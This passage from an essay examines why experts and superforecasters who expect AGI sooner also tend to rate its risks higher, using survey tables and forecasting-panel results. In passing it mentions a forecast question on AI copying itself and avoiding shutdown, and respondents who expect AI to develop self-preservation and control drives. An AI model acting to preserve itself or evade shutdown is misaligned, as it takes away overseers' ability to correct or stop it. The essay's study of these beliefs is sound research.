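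The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer should narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 per cent. The small effect is not very surprising, because people who expected one short-term result to settle the matter would have disagreed less in the first place.

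The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views more than theory would. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a mild example of what they had in mind, and asking the same 22 people again would be useful. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates" (2025).

Both groups put the chance of AGI arriving this century near 90 per cent, so disagreement on that question cannot explain the gap. Their median forecasts for when AI would have as much power over humans as humans have over other species were 405 years apart. Those forecasts are partly about humans losing control, so the difference between them does not reflect timelines alone.

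The deadline of 2100 also links people's estimates of risk to when they expect AGI. Suppose two people both think that AGI, whenever it comes, has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. If one gives AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and the other gives it 30 per cent, their estimates of the risk by 2100 are 18 and 6 per cent, even though they agree about how dangerous AGI is. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, the groups' answers were much closer, though that question also covered more kinds of harm, such as a large fall in human well-being.

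### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute has run a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of its superforecasters ranked in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament.

In the first report, the Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly presented the answers to one question as panellists' own probabilities. The question had asked them how the panel itself would later judge the pace of AI progress. The institute revised the report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

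Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI, from a survey in April and May 2026. Here AGI means a commercially available system that does two things:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
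- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who gave exactly the median expert's answers would therefore put only a 40 per cent chance on AGI by 2050, a date people often quote without the condition. The panel also answered before much of the year's progress. Its experts did not expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2030, but by Naam's extrapolation of METR's data, AI had already passed that mark by September.

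Comparing the panel's three groups across two surveys gives a surprisingly regular pattern:

| Group | Median year for AI to complete 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Major AI-driven harm event by 2050 (median) | Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 70% | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 62% | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 35% | 42.0% |

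A major harm event is one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The sooner a group expects capable AI, the more likely it thinks such an event is, and the more of its members expect AI to do good overall. With only three groups, this pattern could be chance, and the 2050 deadline again matters because AI that arrives earlier has more time to have effects before then. But the table does not fit the idea that people with short timelines are simply pessimists.

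The best evidence that speed itself affects people's estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. They answered once assuming slow progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, which lets it match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

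| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Panellists of all kinds wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Rapid progress had a much smaller effect on forecasts of everyday harms. For example, the median expert expected cybercrime losses in 2031 to be 52 per cent higher with rapid progress.

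The median expert puts the risk by 2100 8 percentage points higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. In the formula for total risk, moving 10 points of probability from slow progress to rapid would therefore add only 0.8 points. Someone certain of rapid progress would put the risk five times as high as someone certain of slow progress, but the final estimates of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160. Those groups used a stricter definition of catastrophe, but it is hard to see how beliefs about speed alone could produce such a large gap.

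### Field's two clusters

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about existential risk. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. Two-thirds were academics. His survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

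Their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

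The survey's main question about dates was when people *should* build AGI. People in the "tool" cluster wanted it sooner, but that doesn't show when they expected it. The closest thing to a forecast was the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Forty-two per cent of respondents agreed with it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. But a person could reject the statement because they think AGI is near, or because they think it is worth worrying about even if it is far off.

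Many respondents did not know the arguments for concern, and 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Those more familiar with the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Reading a short passage about AI risk also changed few minds. As in the AI Impacts survey, people who were already worried may have sought out the literature.

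### What could link the two beliefs

Besides the effect of deadlines, there are several reasons why early dates and high risks might go together. They make different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | A test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed really adds to the danger | People raise their risk estimate when they come to expect faster progress | Ask the same people about both every year |
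| A shared view of how capable AI can become | Early dates go with more extreme benefits as well as more extreme harms | Compare people who expect equally capable AI |
| Worried people choose safety work | The link is strong between professions and weak within each | Question students before they choose a career, then follow them |
| AI companies gain from hype | Company staff name early dates, and their public forecasts are more dramatic than their private ones | Compare anonymous forecasts with public statements |
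| A taste for dramatic stories | The same people expect more wars, pandemics and other disasters | Ask about disasters that have nothing to do with AI |

The 2026 panel gives the first explanation some support, since differences in career or temperament can't explain why the same person gives different answers for slow and rapid progress. The effect may look larger than it is, because asking about both together invites people to give different numbers. The rapid case also assumes much more capable AI, so the answers don't separate the effect of speed from that of capability.

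A shared view of what AI can become would explain more of the evidence. It would explain why people at the AGI conferences and respondents who studied in Asia gave high chances to both extreme outcomes, and why superforecasters on the panel expected both more accidents and more benefits than the public did. It also fits the adversarial collaboration, in which the two groups agreed that AI would overtake people at most mental work but disagreed about how much power would follow. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used podcast interviews with leading optimists and pessimists and reached a compatible conclusion, that they differ mostly in their forecasts and ideas of cause and effect, and much less in their morals.

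Self-selection has clearly shaped the samples. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from one fellowship programme, and the worried half of the collaboration came through one network. Friends and colleagues may also influence one another. In the collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Selection can also hide a link between expecting AGI soon and expecting harm. If either belief is enough to draw someone into safety work, safety researchers who expect AGI late will mostly be people who think it very dangerous, so the two beliefs could even appear negatively correlated within the field.

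Commercial interest is a better explanation for early AGI forecasts than for fear of AGI. Comments on Introducing LEAP summarise early results in which industry leaders expected much faster progress than the panel's experts or the public did. But the anonymous surveys do not show that company staff are more afraid of AGI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, industry and university respondents both gave a median extinction risk of 5 per cent, and in Field's small sample, people in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated. Executives might still talk about danger in public to make their products sound powerful, and an anonymous survey would not reveal this.

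The taste for drama is the hardest explanation to judge. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that worried people have to rely on long theoretical arguments because nothing like AGI has happened before. Another agreed that this was probably right but still suspected bias, because AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas superforecasters would lose little by admitting a mistake. Both readers' explanations could be true. The 2026 panel asked about catastrophes from any cause as well as from AI, so its data could show whether the people who fear AI most also expect the most harm from other causes.

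That panel could test most of these explanations together. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an earlier round on whether AI-driven research could set off an explosion in capabilities, so many of the same people have now given their views on the mechanism, the date and the danger. Researchers could compare each panellist's date for AGI with the risk they gave on the assumption of rapid progress, so that everyone is imagining the same pace up to 2030. If people with early dates still gave higher risks, the explanation would have to be something other than their expectations about the next few years, such as their view of AI's limits, their profession or their temperament. If the link disappeared, beliefs about speed would probably account for most of it.

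Following the same people over time would be better still. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 of the panel's experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's importance twice, and 15 per cent of them raised their forecast by more than one point on a ten-point scale. Asking them twice about when AGI will arrive and how much harm it will do would show whether those who came to expect it sooner also came to expect more harm. Müller and Bostrom's raw answers have been public for years, so anyone could start with a simpler calculation on those.
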